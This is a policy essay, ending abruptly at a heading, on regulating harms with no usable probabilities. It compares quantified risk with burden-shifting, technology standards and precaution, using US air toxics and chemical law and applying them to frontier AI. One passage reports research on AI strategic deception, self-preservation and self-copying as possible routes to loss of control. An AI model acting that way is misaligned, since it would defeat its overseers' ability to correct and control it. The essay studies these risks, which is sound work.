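# Governing harms that cannot be estimated in advance: alternatives to risk quantification, from chemicals and drugs to frontier AI

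## Harms without usable probabilities, and the main ways to govern them

Much safety regulation rests on quantified risk. A regulator estimates how likely a harm is and how large it would be, multiplies the two, and compares the result with a level the law accepts. This method works well where accidents happen often enough to count, but it cannot be used where nobody can defend a figure for the probability. Lawmakers have faced that problem many times, with untested industrial chemicals, new drugs, the first nuclear power stations, and now frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their day.

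Lawmakers have responded with rules that can apply before anyone has estimated the probability of harm. A statute can require a company to prove that its product is safe, admit a product in stages, make its maker pay for any resulting harm, allow only reversible steps, or ban an act outright. Each approach raises the questions of what officials must know instead of a probability, and whether an estimate is reintroduced later, at a point where nobody has to defend it.

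### Probability times severity

Suppose a tank of toxic gas stands beside a housing estate. Engineers with long records of similar tanks put the chance of a serious leak at 1 in 10,000 a year, and expect a leak to kill 20 people. The expected harm is 1/10,000 × 20 = 0.002 deaths a year. If the regulator tolerates at most 0.001, the tank fails. A second valve that cuts the chance of a leak to 1 in 40,000 lowers the expected harm to 0.0005, and the tank passes. The valve averts 0.0015 deaths a year, so a regulator that values a life saved at $10 million should require it if it costs less than $15,000 a year.

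International product-safety standards define risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to AI. The definition does not determine how much risk is tolerable, so that has to be decided separately. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) lists five tasks, taken from the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, that every risk-based regulator must perform: identify who or what is at risk, set the tolerable level, assess the risks, sort them into categories, and attach rules and resources to the categories. Only assessing the risks is a matter of measurement, while the other four tasks are decisions about whose harm counts and how much of it a society will tolerate.

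Now suppose the tank is of a new design, and the engineers can say only that the chance of a leak is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Expected deaths then range from 0.0002 a year, a fifth of the tolerable level, to 0.02, twenty times that level. The calculation can't show whether the risk is tolerable, so the outcome depends on the default, meaning what the law allows or forbids while the question of safety is still open. If officials need an estimate before they may restrict the tank, it stays in use. The US Supreme Court's 1980 benzene ruling left workplace regulators in roughly this position. The law could instead require the owner to have an estimate before filling the tank, in which case it would stay empty.

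### Four states of knowledge

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). An insurer that covers ten thousand houses against fire faces risk, because it can use the frequency of past fires to set a premium. The founder of a firm in a new trade faces uncertainty, because there is no set of similar cases from which to calculate a frequency. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes Knight's uncertainty as the state in which one can list the events but cannot assign them probabilities. This is now usually called deep uncertainty or Knightian uncertainty.

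Risk, in the sense that regulation needs, is a possible harm whose probability and size someone can estimate on defensible grounds. A regulator has to impose its estimate on a company that will contest it, so it needs grounds that would persuade someone who started from a different figure. Statisticians in the tradition of Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage object that a probability always exists, because anyone willing to choose between bets reveals one. They may be right, but a personal probability is of little help to a regulator because it guides only the person who holds it.

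Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, added a second dimension. Stirling considers how firmly we know the outcomes as well as their probabilities, which gives four states. Under risk, both are firm, as with next year's road deaths in a large country. Under uncertainty, the outcomes are clear but the probabilities are not. For example, we can describe a radiological bomb in a city centre, but nobody can say how likely one is. Under ambiguity, people disagree about the outcomes themselves, sometimes even when the probabilities are well known. A herbicide-tolerant crop will almost certainly leave fewer weeds in the field, but a farmer and an ornithologist may disagree about whether that is a benefit. Under ignorance, even the list of outcomes is incomplete. Engineers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930 because the gases did not burn and were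 barely toxic, and nobody identified damage to the ozone layer as a possible outcome until the 1970s.

Carpenter and colleagues think that frontier AI involves ignorance as well as deep uncertainty. When a new drug may injure the liver, doctors know what liver injury looks like, what it does to patients and how to detect it with a laboratory test. They don't yet know how often the new drug causes it at a given dose. Medicine needed more than a century to build the vocabularies and reporting systems that make such counting possible. Nobody has a complete list of what to count for frontier AI, yet probabilities are supposed to sum to one over a set of outcomes that somebody can describe.

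This is too sweeping if it covers everything AI might do. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about double the 2022 figure, and AI will affect those losses in ways that forecasters can at least debate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert expected reported losses in 2031 to be $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The higher forecast is about one and a half times the lower, a range that a regulator can work with. The rarer and larger harms are the ones without usable probabilities.

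### Why some frontier AI harms resist estimation

Estimates of rare harms normally start from comparable events. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction through AI is too unlike anything in the historical record for past frequencies to give odds for it. Earlier technical breakthroughs and disasters offer qualitative lessons, but choosing one of them as the base rate would assume the answer.

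Engineers can sometimes estimate risk without records of past accidents by calculating from a known mechanism. Analysts of nuclear plants, for example, estimate the probability of core damage by tracing sequences of failures through the plant. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this technique does not carry over directly to AI. Analysts can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts of that kind. Developers produce a network by running an optimisation procedure over data and, as Touzet and colleagues point out, end up without a blueprint of its internal logic.

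There is also no agreement on how a disaster would come about. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 empirical studies of eight properties that might lead to humans losing control of an AI system, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", and they stress that this is a rating of the evidence and not a probability. The two available studies of self-copying had conflicting findings, and no study scored high on whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. Some of the missing evidence may never be gathered, because a fully realistic test of the most dangerous behaviours would itself be irresponsible.

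AI systems also change faster than drugs. A drug in the pharmacy is chemically the same as the drug in the trial, so evidence about it stays relevant. In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published work on models available up to mid-2025, which they describe as already a generation behind. Developers also retrain models after release, and users connect them to new tools. By the time anyone has enough useful data about a system, fewer people are using it.

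Finally, some of the harm would come from people, such as terrorists, who study the defences against them and adapt. Carpenter and colleagues discuss an exercise at the research organisation RAND in which teams of researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little appreciable difference to the viability of their plans. This is evidence about those teams and that model, but it leaves open whether the same people would later converge on a deadlier weapon or find a use for the model that the exercise had not covered. Wisakanto and colleagues extend the worry to the AI system itself, which may find routes to failure that its designers had not mapped.

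### How far apart the experts are

Experts give probabilities anyway. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the spread of answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a study that compared a group of sceptics with a group of worried forecasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts rate anonymously, read one another's reasons and rate again. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects figures that individual researchers have given publicly.

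| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kauk | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70% |
| Lohn | Sceptical and concerned groups | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.1% and 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
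| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm, by 2030, from AI with dangerous capabilities | Mean 21.5% |
| Klainerman | Three researchers, individually | Extinction | Over 10% within a decade; about 50%, no date; 70% within three years without regulation or a slowdown |

The rows concern different events, so comparing estimates down the last column exaggerates the disagreement. Comparing estimates within a row avoids this problem. The two groups in Lohn's brief differ by a factor of 250, and a factor of 100 was enough to make the tank decision in the example above undecidable. People disagree less about smaller harms. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the probability at 62%, and its median superforecaster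 (a person with an outstanding record on short-range questions) put it at 70%.

A regulator cannot make these forecasts robust by taking their median. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* reports that median dates for human-level AI differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question concerned automating labour or matching people at most professions. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies. Their threshold for catastrophe also puts deaths, financial losses and the collapse of democratic norms on one scale, so the probability itself depends on the contested judgements about outcomes that Stirling calls ambiguity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether accuracy on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones until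 more of its questions resolve in 2030.

Language models agree more closely than the human respondents do. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 models, and their median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks these answers probably reflect published polls and the training choices of the models' makers, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The agreement therefore gives officials little information beyond the human opinions it draws on.

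### What quantification can still do

Defenders of quantification know this, and they have a serious case. Officials who refuse to estimate still have to decide, and if they don't write down their assumptions, nobody can check them. Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to document the evidence and assumptions for each path to harm, and to place likelihood and severity in bands an order of magnitude wide instead of giving falsely precise figures.

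The fullest programme comes from the research organisation SaferAI, in the paper by Touzet and colleagues. They define risk modelling as the combination of scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. They argue that scenarios alone cannot support trade-offs, and that estimates made without scenarios leave gaps where parts of the risk are unknown. In one arrangement they sketch, developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with tolerance thresholds set in advance.

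The estimated probability of harm depends heavily on how the steps leading to it are related. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cyberattack requires three steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 1 time in 1,000. But a group that can manage the first step is probably good at the others. If success at the first raises the chance of each of the other two to 1 in 2, the probability of a successful attack is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 40, which is 25 times as high. Touzet and colleagues complain that published work tends to neglect such dependencies, and that developers mostly publish scores on capability tests, which are inputs to a risk model and not estimates of harm.

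Touzet and colleagues' programme is only partly probabilistic. They found that all five fields they compared (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) combine probabilistic assessment with deterministic guarantees, which are requirements that must hold however unlikely the failure. Developers currently cannot give strong guarantees of this kind for frontier models, and Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI systems whose safety could be verified.

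Carpenter and colleagues start a step earlier, with the list of events. Their model for a precedent is an American exercise in terrorism insurance. In 2024 the federal programme gave insurers a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of caesium-137, a named street corner in Atlanta and a wind direction, and asked for their likely losses. The insurers had to supply a size and no probability. Carpenter and colleagues would have one team write such scenarios for AI and an independent team of underwriters attach both figures, over and over. The simplest version of the mathematics comes from insurance:

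$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophic events up to time t, Z is the loss from each, and X(t) is the total loss. The expected total is again probability times severity. An analyst who relies only on observed events leaves out every kind of catastrophe that has not yet happened. The scenario writers' job is to reduce that omission, but according to the paper they cannot eliminate it, because some events will remain unimagined.

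Lohn's brief instead replaces the single probability with two figures, belief and plausibility. Its main example is a six-sided die of which a player has seen three sides: one has a star and two are blank. Belief is the evidence in favour of a star, which is 1/6 because one side certainly has one. Plausibility is the share that the evidence against a star leaves open, which is 4/6 because two sides certainly have none. A player who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones will put the probability at 1/3, while one who gives each hidden side an even chance of a star will put it at 5/12, and the evidence does not show which estimate is better.

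The general version uses three shares that add up to one: certainty that the harm will occur (C), certainty that it will not (N), and whatever the evidence leaves open (I). For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is C and plausibility is 1 − N. The single probability is C/(C + N), which leaves out I, so very different evidence can produce the same probability. An expert who says 25% may hold shares of 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which makes plausibility 25% too. Shares of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 also give 25%, but then the evidence for catastrophe is almost nil and its plausibility is 99.7%. Lohn shows that the sceptics and the worried forecasters, whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250, could even hold the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and disagree only about how strong the case against it is.

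Belief and plausibility work as lower and upper bounds on the probability in the die example, but Lohn warns that this reading can fail once an analyst merges experts who conflict. The merged figures also depend on how the analyst treats what each expert leaves unsaid. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the analyst treats the rest of each expert's certainty as undecided, their combined belief is 32% and their combined plausibility is 100%. If the analyst treats the rest as certainty that nothing will happen, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both figures, and another gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. The analyst's choices can therefore change belief by a factor of ten, which reintroduces an estimate that nobody is obliged to defend.

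These methods show which step in a chain most affects the result, which disagreements are about evidence and which are about its absence, and where another study would be worth its cost. They still need experts to make judgments where there are no data, and Lohn acknowledges that belief and plausibility, like probability, are attempts to quantify the unknowable. They also need a list of possible outcomes, as when the player knows that the die has six sides. Finally, someone must decide what level of risk is tolerable, and even then the results may not settle the matter. A belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7% don't help a regulator whose threshold is 1% reach a decision.

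### The precautionary principle

Environmental law addresses this problem with the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious or irreversible harm. Governments adopted its best-known version in 1992 as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. This is the weak form of the principle, which doesn't specify how much protection to provide. Principle 15 also refers to "cost-effective measures", so regulators can still compare costs with expected benefits when they apply it.

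The strong form of the precautionary principle requires people to act. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in Wisconsin in 1998, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also says the activity's proponent should bear the burden of proof.

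The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the standard objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Read literally, the principle forbids every option, including the precaution. It forbids building a nuclear power station, which could have an accident, but it also forbids going without one if the country may burn more coal instead, which threatens the climate and people's lungs. Doing nothing also harms people, so the principle forbids that too. Sunstein argues that the principle still seems to give advice because people fix on one vivid danger and overlook the others. Frontier AI also presents risks on both sides. Carpenter and colleagues count faster drug discovery among the benefits of the same systems that might help somebody design a biological weapon.

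The objection succeeds against the literal reading of the precautionary principle, and the better replies narrow the principle. The philosopher Daniel Steel requires the principle to be consistent, so a version strict enough to call for a precaution must not also condemn that precaution. The principle does not recommend a remedy that carries a threat as grave and as well supported as the one it removes. Stephen Gardiner, also a philosopher, limits the strong form to cases where reliable probabilities are missing, some options could end in disaster, and people care comparatively little about the gains they would forgo. In those cases, a rule based only on worst outcomes is reasonable. Sunstein also accepts a narrower principle aimed at catastrophe.

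This answers the charge of paralysis, but it still requires a rough judgement of probability. One can imagine almost any course of action ending in catastrophe, so Gardiner has to add that only realistic threats count, and deciding which threats are realistic means judging roughly how likely they are. That takes much less than a numerical estimate, perhaps only evidence of the kind that Uuk and colleagues grade. They invoke the precautionary principle to argue that weakly plausible evidence of a catastrophic harm calls for a structured search for more evidence.

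Deep uncertainty does not by itself favour precaution, however. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, starts from much the same premise, that nobody can know the outcomes of generative AI in advance, but concludes that managing risk beforehand cannot prevent the unexpected harms. Howell argues that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and that the law should concentrate on redress and insurance. The two sides disagree over whether the harm would leave anyone able to seek redress. Howell's approach is quite sensible for a faulty medical chatbot, but it offers little protection against extinction.

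### Rules that do not wait for an estimate

The simplest alternative to quantifying risk is to shift the burden of proof. Whoever bears the burden must produce evidence and persuade the decision-maker, and loses if the evidence falls short. When the company bears it, the default becomes "forbidden until shown safe", and officials need a standard of adequate proof instead of a probability. The company may try to meet that standard with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Deciding what counts as "safe enough" can still involve an unstated estimate of risk.

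Staged licensing gives permission in steps, each allowing wider exposure only after evidence from the step before. For this to work, the early steps must produce useful evidence while keeping any harm survivable.

A technology-based standard requires firms to match the performance of the best available controls, whatever the estimated risk. To set one, officials must observe what the best firms achieve, but they don't need to estimate how many lives the controls would save.

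Strict liability requires a party to pay for harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, whereas under negligence it pays only if it failed to take such care. A court needs to establish the damage and its cause only after the event, so the company and its insurer have to guess beforehand at what the regulator could not estimate. Strict liability is much less effective against a judgment-proof company, which could not pay the damages it would owe and so has little reason to fear them.

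Under a reversibility requirement, a company or agency may take a step only if someone can stop or undo it within a stated time. Applying the requirement means judging whether a way to do so exists and works. This is hard to judge for open weights, which are model parameters that a developer publishes for anyone to download, copy and modify.

A rights-based rule protects a person's entitlement and does not let anyone trade it against benefits to others. Its strictest form is a ban. To write one, lawmakers need a clear description of the forbidden act and a reason to consider it wrong, but in principle they do not have to forecast how much harm the act would do.

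## US toxic air pollutants: twenty years of waiting for risk estimates

Between 1970 and 1990, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to determine what level of a toxic air pollutant was safe before it could limit emissions, and it set final limits for only seven pollutants. In 1990 Congress told the agency to make plants match the best performers in their industry first and assess the remaining risk later. Because the industries stayed much the same, the change allows an unusually direct comparison between a rule that depends on a risk estimate and a technology-based standard.

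### An ample margin of safety

The 1970 version of section 112 of the Clean Air Act required EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and limit each one to provide "an ample margin of safety to protect public health". This is workable for pollutants with a known safe threshold. If nobody falls ill below 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, a limit of 0.5 leaves a hundredfold margin. But many carcinogens have no known threshold. Regulators assumed that any dose, however small, added to the chance of cancer, so only a limit of zero would provide a margin of safety. A zero limit on benzene or arsenic would have closed refineries and smelters, which EPA was unwilling to do.

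In 1976 EPA tried to avoid this problem for vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic, by setting the limit at the lowest level that available technology could reach. Environmental groups fought this approach, and in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that EPA could not rely on feasibility alone. The agency first had to decide what level of risk was "safe" without looking at costs, and could consider costs only when it added the margin of safety. The court accepted that "safe" need not mean free of risk. In a 1989 rule on benzene emissions, EPA responded that it would normally accept a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, and would try to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million.

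Section 112 favoured polluters by default, because it did not restrict a pollutant until EPA had listed it. Listing also started a short legal deadline for setting a limit, so officials without a defensible estimate had a good reason not to list. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026), EPA had listed eight pollutants by 1990 and finished standards for seven: asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, benzene, arsenic and radionuclides. At seven every twenty years, EPA would have needed 540 years to set standards for the 189 substances that Congress eventually listed. Politics and thin budgets explain some of the delay.

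### The benzene ruling

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces under a different statute, had found a way to regulate carcinogens without estimating their risk. It presumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless there was clear proof otherwise, and it set limits at the lowest feasible level. In effect, this put the burden of proof on industry, as European law later did for chemicals in general. In 1978 OSHA applied the policy to benzene and cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1.

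There was strong evidence that benzene causes leukaemia at high concentrations. A government study of two Ohio factories had found at least five times the expected number of cases among workers exposed in the 1940s, although the report wrongly put their exposure at no more than 15 parts per million. There was very little evidence either way at 10 parts per million, and OSHA did not estimate how many cases the lower limit would prevent. It did estimate that employers would spend about $266 million on engineering controls, around $200 million on first-year operations and $34 million in each later year to reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers. In the part of the refining industry that made benzene, the initial cost would be $82,000 for each of 300 workers.

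In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on benzene by five votes to four, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice John Paul Stevens's main opinion held that OSHA must first find that the substance poses a "significant" risk in the workplace and that a lower limit is therefore needed. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. Stevens left OSHA to choose a threshold between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million. He also allowed the agency to lean towards overestimating the danger where the science was unsettled.

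Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting for four justices, accused the plurality of ignoring the plain meaning of the statute. He also objected on practical grounds that workers would now bear the burden of scientific uncertainty, because they would go on breathing 10 parts per million if nobody could measure the risk at that level.

That is roughly what happened, at least for a while. OSHA produced a quantitative risk assessment and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, nine years after its first attempt. In 1989 it tried to revise its limits for 428 substances in a single rule, but a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance. Most of OSHA's exposure limits still date from the early 1970s. The U.S. Supreme Court had held in 1981, in a case about cotton dust, that OSHA did not have to weigh costs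 against benefits once it had shown a significant risk, so the cost of the controls was not the legal obstacle.

A Justice Department brief describes the test's effect on cottonseed oil mills. All the medical experts agreed that the dust there had some biological activity similar to that of cotton textile dust, which damages workers' lungs. But in 1985 the government found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower exposure limits would reduce. OSHA kept a requirement for health checks, which the experts had recommended partly to collect the missing evidence from the workers themselves.

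### Copying the best plants

Congress had banned carcinogenic food additives in 1958, but banning every carcinogenic emission would have meant banning steel and petrol. In 1990, after a Senate committee complained that EPA was listing pollutants too slowly, Congress rewrote section 112. It wrote a list of 189 substances into the statute and told EPA to regulate them by industry category, setting the first limits for every category by 2000. EPA could set these limits without showing how many cancers each substance caused at the levels people breathed.

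For large plants, those that emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several combined, the limits must reflect the "maximum achievable control technology". The law also sets a floor for how strict the limits must be. In a category with 30 or more existing plants, the floor is the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent of plants for which EPA has data. In a smaller category, it is the average achieved by the best five.

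Suppose 50 plants make the same resin. The best 12 percent are six plants, which emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 grams of a listed solvent per tonne of resin. The other 44 emit between 8 and 60 grams. The floor is

$$\frac{2+3+3+4+5+7}{6} = 4 \text{ grams per tonne.}$$

All 50 plants must emit no more than 4 grams, including the two among the best six that emit 5 and 7. A newly built plant must match the best-controlled similar plant, at 2 grams. In practice, EPA allows for day-to-day variation, so the published limit is usually looser than the simple average.

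The U.S. Code excludes some plants that have only recently reached the strictest emission rate recognised elsewhere in the Act, so one plant's new equipment doesn't immediately tighten the rule for everybody else. If the 2-gram plant is excluded, 49 plants remain and the best six emit 3, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 grams, so the floor rises to 5 grams.

The floor would be 4 grams whether the solvent caused one cancer a year or a thousand. Cost doesn't affect the floor either, because some plants already meet it. EPA considers cost only when deciding whether to set a limit stricter than the floor.

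EPA has since issued standards for well over 100 categories of industry. Its national inventory shows emissions of toxic air pollutants falling by about 74 percent between 1990 and 2017, although much of the inventory consists of engineering calculations instead of measurements at the stack. Cleaner vehicles and fuels also contributed to the decline. Power plants got their first national limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants in 2012, and EPA estimated that their mercury emissions were 86 percent lower in 2017 than in 2010. The switch from coal to gas contributed to that drop. Even with a generous allowance for these other causes, the second version of section 112 achieved far more than the first.

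### The estimates come back

Congress required EPA to return to the question of risk within eight years of setting each standard. In this "residual risk review" the agency asks whether the plants' remaining emissions leave an ample margin of safety, using two numbers from its 1989 benzene rule. It must address lifetime cancer risks above 1 in 10,000, may ignore those below 1 in a million, and has discretion in between. At least every eight years, it must also conduct a separate "technology review" and tighten the standard "as necessary" in light of better controls. EPA missed many of these deadlines and completed a large batch of reviews only under court order. In most categories it concluded that the technology-based limits had already made the risk acceptable.

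Ethylene oxide shows how much regulation can depend on the risk estimate. Companies use this gas to sterilise medical devices that heat or moisture would damage. EPA set technology-based limits for sterilising plants in 1994 and concluded in its 2006 risk review that they protected the public with an ample margin of safety. In 2016 its scientists finished a new assessment. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026) reports that the new estimate of cancer risk per unit of exposure was about 60 times the one EPA had used in 2006. Under the old estimate, the nearest neighbours of a hypothetical plant might face a risk of 5 in a million, and EPA could leave the plant alone. Under the new estimate, the same emissions would mean a risk of 300 in a million, three times the highest level EPA normally accepts.

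EPA set stricter limits for the larger sterilisers in 2024 after a second risk review, but now proposes to withdraw them. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), the March proposal, argues that Congress authorised only one risk review per category, since the statute requires repeated technology reviews but does not mention repeated risk reviews. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, replies that the Act's structure and purpose oblige EPA to conduct more. If EPA is right, the law fixes the official view of a chemical's danger at what scientists believed eight years after the first standard. But in 2006, EPA told critics of its first review that it could revisit any rule if enough evidence appeared.

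The proposal also criticizes the 2016 estimate as too uncertain. EPA staff calculated in 2019 that using a different statistical model, and a central estimate instead of a cautious upper bound, could have lowered the figure by up to a factor of five. The uncertainty is real, but even a fivefold reduction would leave the estimate at 12 times the one behind the 2006 decision, instead of 60 times.

For power plants, EPA has begun using the risk estimate in the technology review itself. In 2024 it cut the limit on particles that carry toxic metals from 0.030 to 0.010 pounds per million British thermal units of heat. It had already found that the highest cancer risk from these metals at any coal plant was only 0.3 in a million, so it based the cut on what other plants were achieving. EPA found that 93 percent of the industry already met the new limit. EPA (2026) repealed that limit in February,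 along with a stricter mercury limit for plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal. One of its two reasons for repealing the particle limit was that costs deserve extra weight in a technology review when the remaining cancer risk is below 1 in a million.

Hart-Curran (2026), in *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*, points out that this merges two reviews that earlier administrations, including the first Trump administration, had kept separate. EPA answers that emissions matter because they affect health, so it makes sense to ask how large those effects are. That argument is reasonable, and the 2024 rule was vulnerable to it because its expected compliance costs were $790 million over ten years, against $390 million in health and climate benefits that EPA could express in money.

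That total left out the benefits of emitting less mercury and other toxic metals because EPA could not put a dollar value on them, though in 2024 the agency called them significant. In its 2026 analysis, EPA counts $670 million in savings for power companies and projects 1,422 extra pounds of mercury in 2030, an increase of 23 percent. Citing uncertainty, it puts no dollar value on any harm to health, which has the same effect on the calculation as assuming the harm is zero. Environmental groups represented in part by Earthjustice (2026) challenged the repeal in court in March, and the Senate later refused to take up a resolution against it.

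President Trump has also given 202 individual facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico temporary exemptions from new clean-air rules (Lipton and Joselow, 2026, *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass*). The Act allows such exemptions where national security requires them and the necessary technology is unavailable, but Lipton and Joselow found that the equipment was readily available. One exempted facility, a steriliser near Richmond, Virginia, accidentally released 580 pounds of ethylene oxide in April 2026, more than the 400 pounds its permit allows in a year.

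### Objections to technology-based standards

The legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart made the classic economic objection in *Reforming Environmental Law* (1985), arguing that uniform controls waste money because they ignore differences between plants in the cost and benefit of cutting pollution. A resin plant in a desert, for example, must meet the same 4-gram limit as one beside a school. They preferred tradable permits, which let the plants that can cut pollution most cheaply make most of the cuts. Howard Latin, another legal scholar, replied the same year that critics were comparing real technology standards with an ideal alternative that no agency had the information to run. The history of section 112 supports Latin on this point. Trading also suits toxic pollutants poorly, because the school's neighbours gain nothing when the desert plant cuts its emissions instead.

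A more serious weakness, which ethylene oxide illustrates, is that a plant can match the best in its industry and still be dangerous, because the best plants may be dangerous too. Only a risk estimate can show this, so section 112 needs its second stage. How well that stage protects people depends on officials' willingness to update the estimates, and outsiders now find it harder to check whether they do so. *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) reported in August that the cancer risk estimates communities had relied on for decades were missing this year.

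The method also depends on controls that already work. EPA's 1994 standards for sterilisers covered the vents that clear gas from a chamber when workers open its door. Several plants that burned off this gas then had explosions because it had become too concentrated. EPA could not conclude that anyone knew how to control the vents safely, so it removed the limits in 2001. The vents then had no federal limit until the 2024 rule.

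An industry with a handful of firms and no proven controls would have this problem from the start. If five companies developed frontier models, the rule for small categories would take the average of the best five, which is the average of the whole industry. That could still help with problems such as protecting model weights from theft, where other industries have methods worth copying and the laggards would have to catch up. But harms such as loss of control have no measure equivalent to grams per tonne. A regulator could require every developer to run the same tests as its most careful rival without knowing whether those tests make anyone safer.

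## Industrial chemicals in the US and the EU: who has to prove safety

The United States and the European Union regulate many of the same industrial chemicals, but for decades they treated untested substances in nearly opposite ways. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which Congress passed in 1976, an existing chemical stayed on sale unless EPA proved that it posed an unreasonable risk. Under the EU's 2006 REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), a company that has filed no safety data may not sell the substance. REACH only partly reversed the burden of proof, despite what people often say, because that burden has several parts and REACH moved some of them more than others.

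### Four settings of a burden of proof

Lawmakers decide who must produce the data, which usually means paying for the tests. They also decide who must persuade the official or court, and therefore loses if the evidence is inconclusive. They set how strong the proof must be, and they choose the default. A law can combine these choices in different ways, for example by making a company pay for tests but leaving the agency to prove harm from the results. Lawmakers drafting AI bills face the same four choices.

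Any combination will produce some errors. A false clearance leaves a harmful substance on the market, and a false alarm keeps a harmless one off it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 chemicals are harmful. Existing studies correctly indicate harm for 30 of these, wrongly indicate safety for 5, and are inconclusive for 65. For the 900 harmless chemicals, the studies correctly indicate safety for 300, wrongly indicate harm for 10, and are inconclusive for 590.

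| | On the market | Off the market |
|---|---|---|
| **100 harmful chemicals** | False clearances: 70 if the agency must prove harm, 5 if the maker must prove safety | Correct: 30 or 95 |
| **900 harmless chemicals** | Correct: 890 or 300 | False alarms: 10 if the agency must prove harm, 600 if the maker must prove safety |

The difference comes entirely from the 655 chemicals with inconclusive evidence. Moving the burden of persuasion to the maker prevents 65 false clearances but adds 590 false alarms, about nine for each false clearance prevented. The shift is worthwhile if a harmful chemical in use does more than about nine times as much damage as the loss of a harmless one. Lawmakers who shift the burden therefore don't need to estimate the probability that any particular chemical is harmful, but they still rely on a rough guess about how many untested chemicals are.

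A stricter standard of proof clears more harmful chemicals if the agency has to prove harm, and blocks more safe ones if the maker has to prove safety. Whether a chemical can be sold during review determines which error people live with until the review ends. If a harmful chemical stays on sale during a ten-year review, people use it for ten more years.

A duty to produce data can reduce both errors. Suppose new tests correctly classify 50 of the 65 harmful chemicals and 450 of the 590 harmless ones that had inconclusive results. False clearances fall from 70 to 20 if the agency must prove harm, and false alarms fall from 600 to 150 if the maker must prove safety. Someone has to pay for the tests, and the testing has to be honest and competent.

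### Why TSCA produced so little evidence

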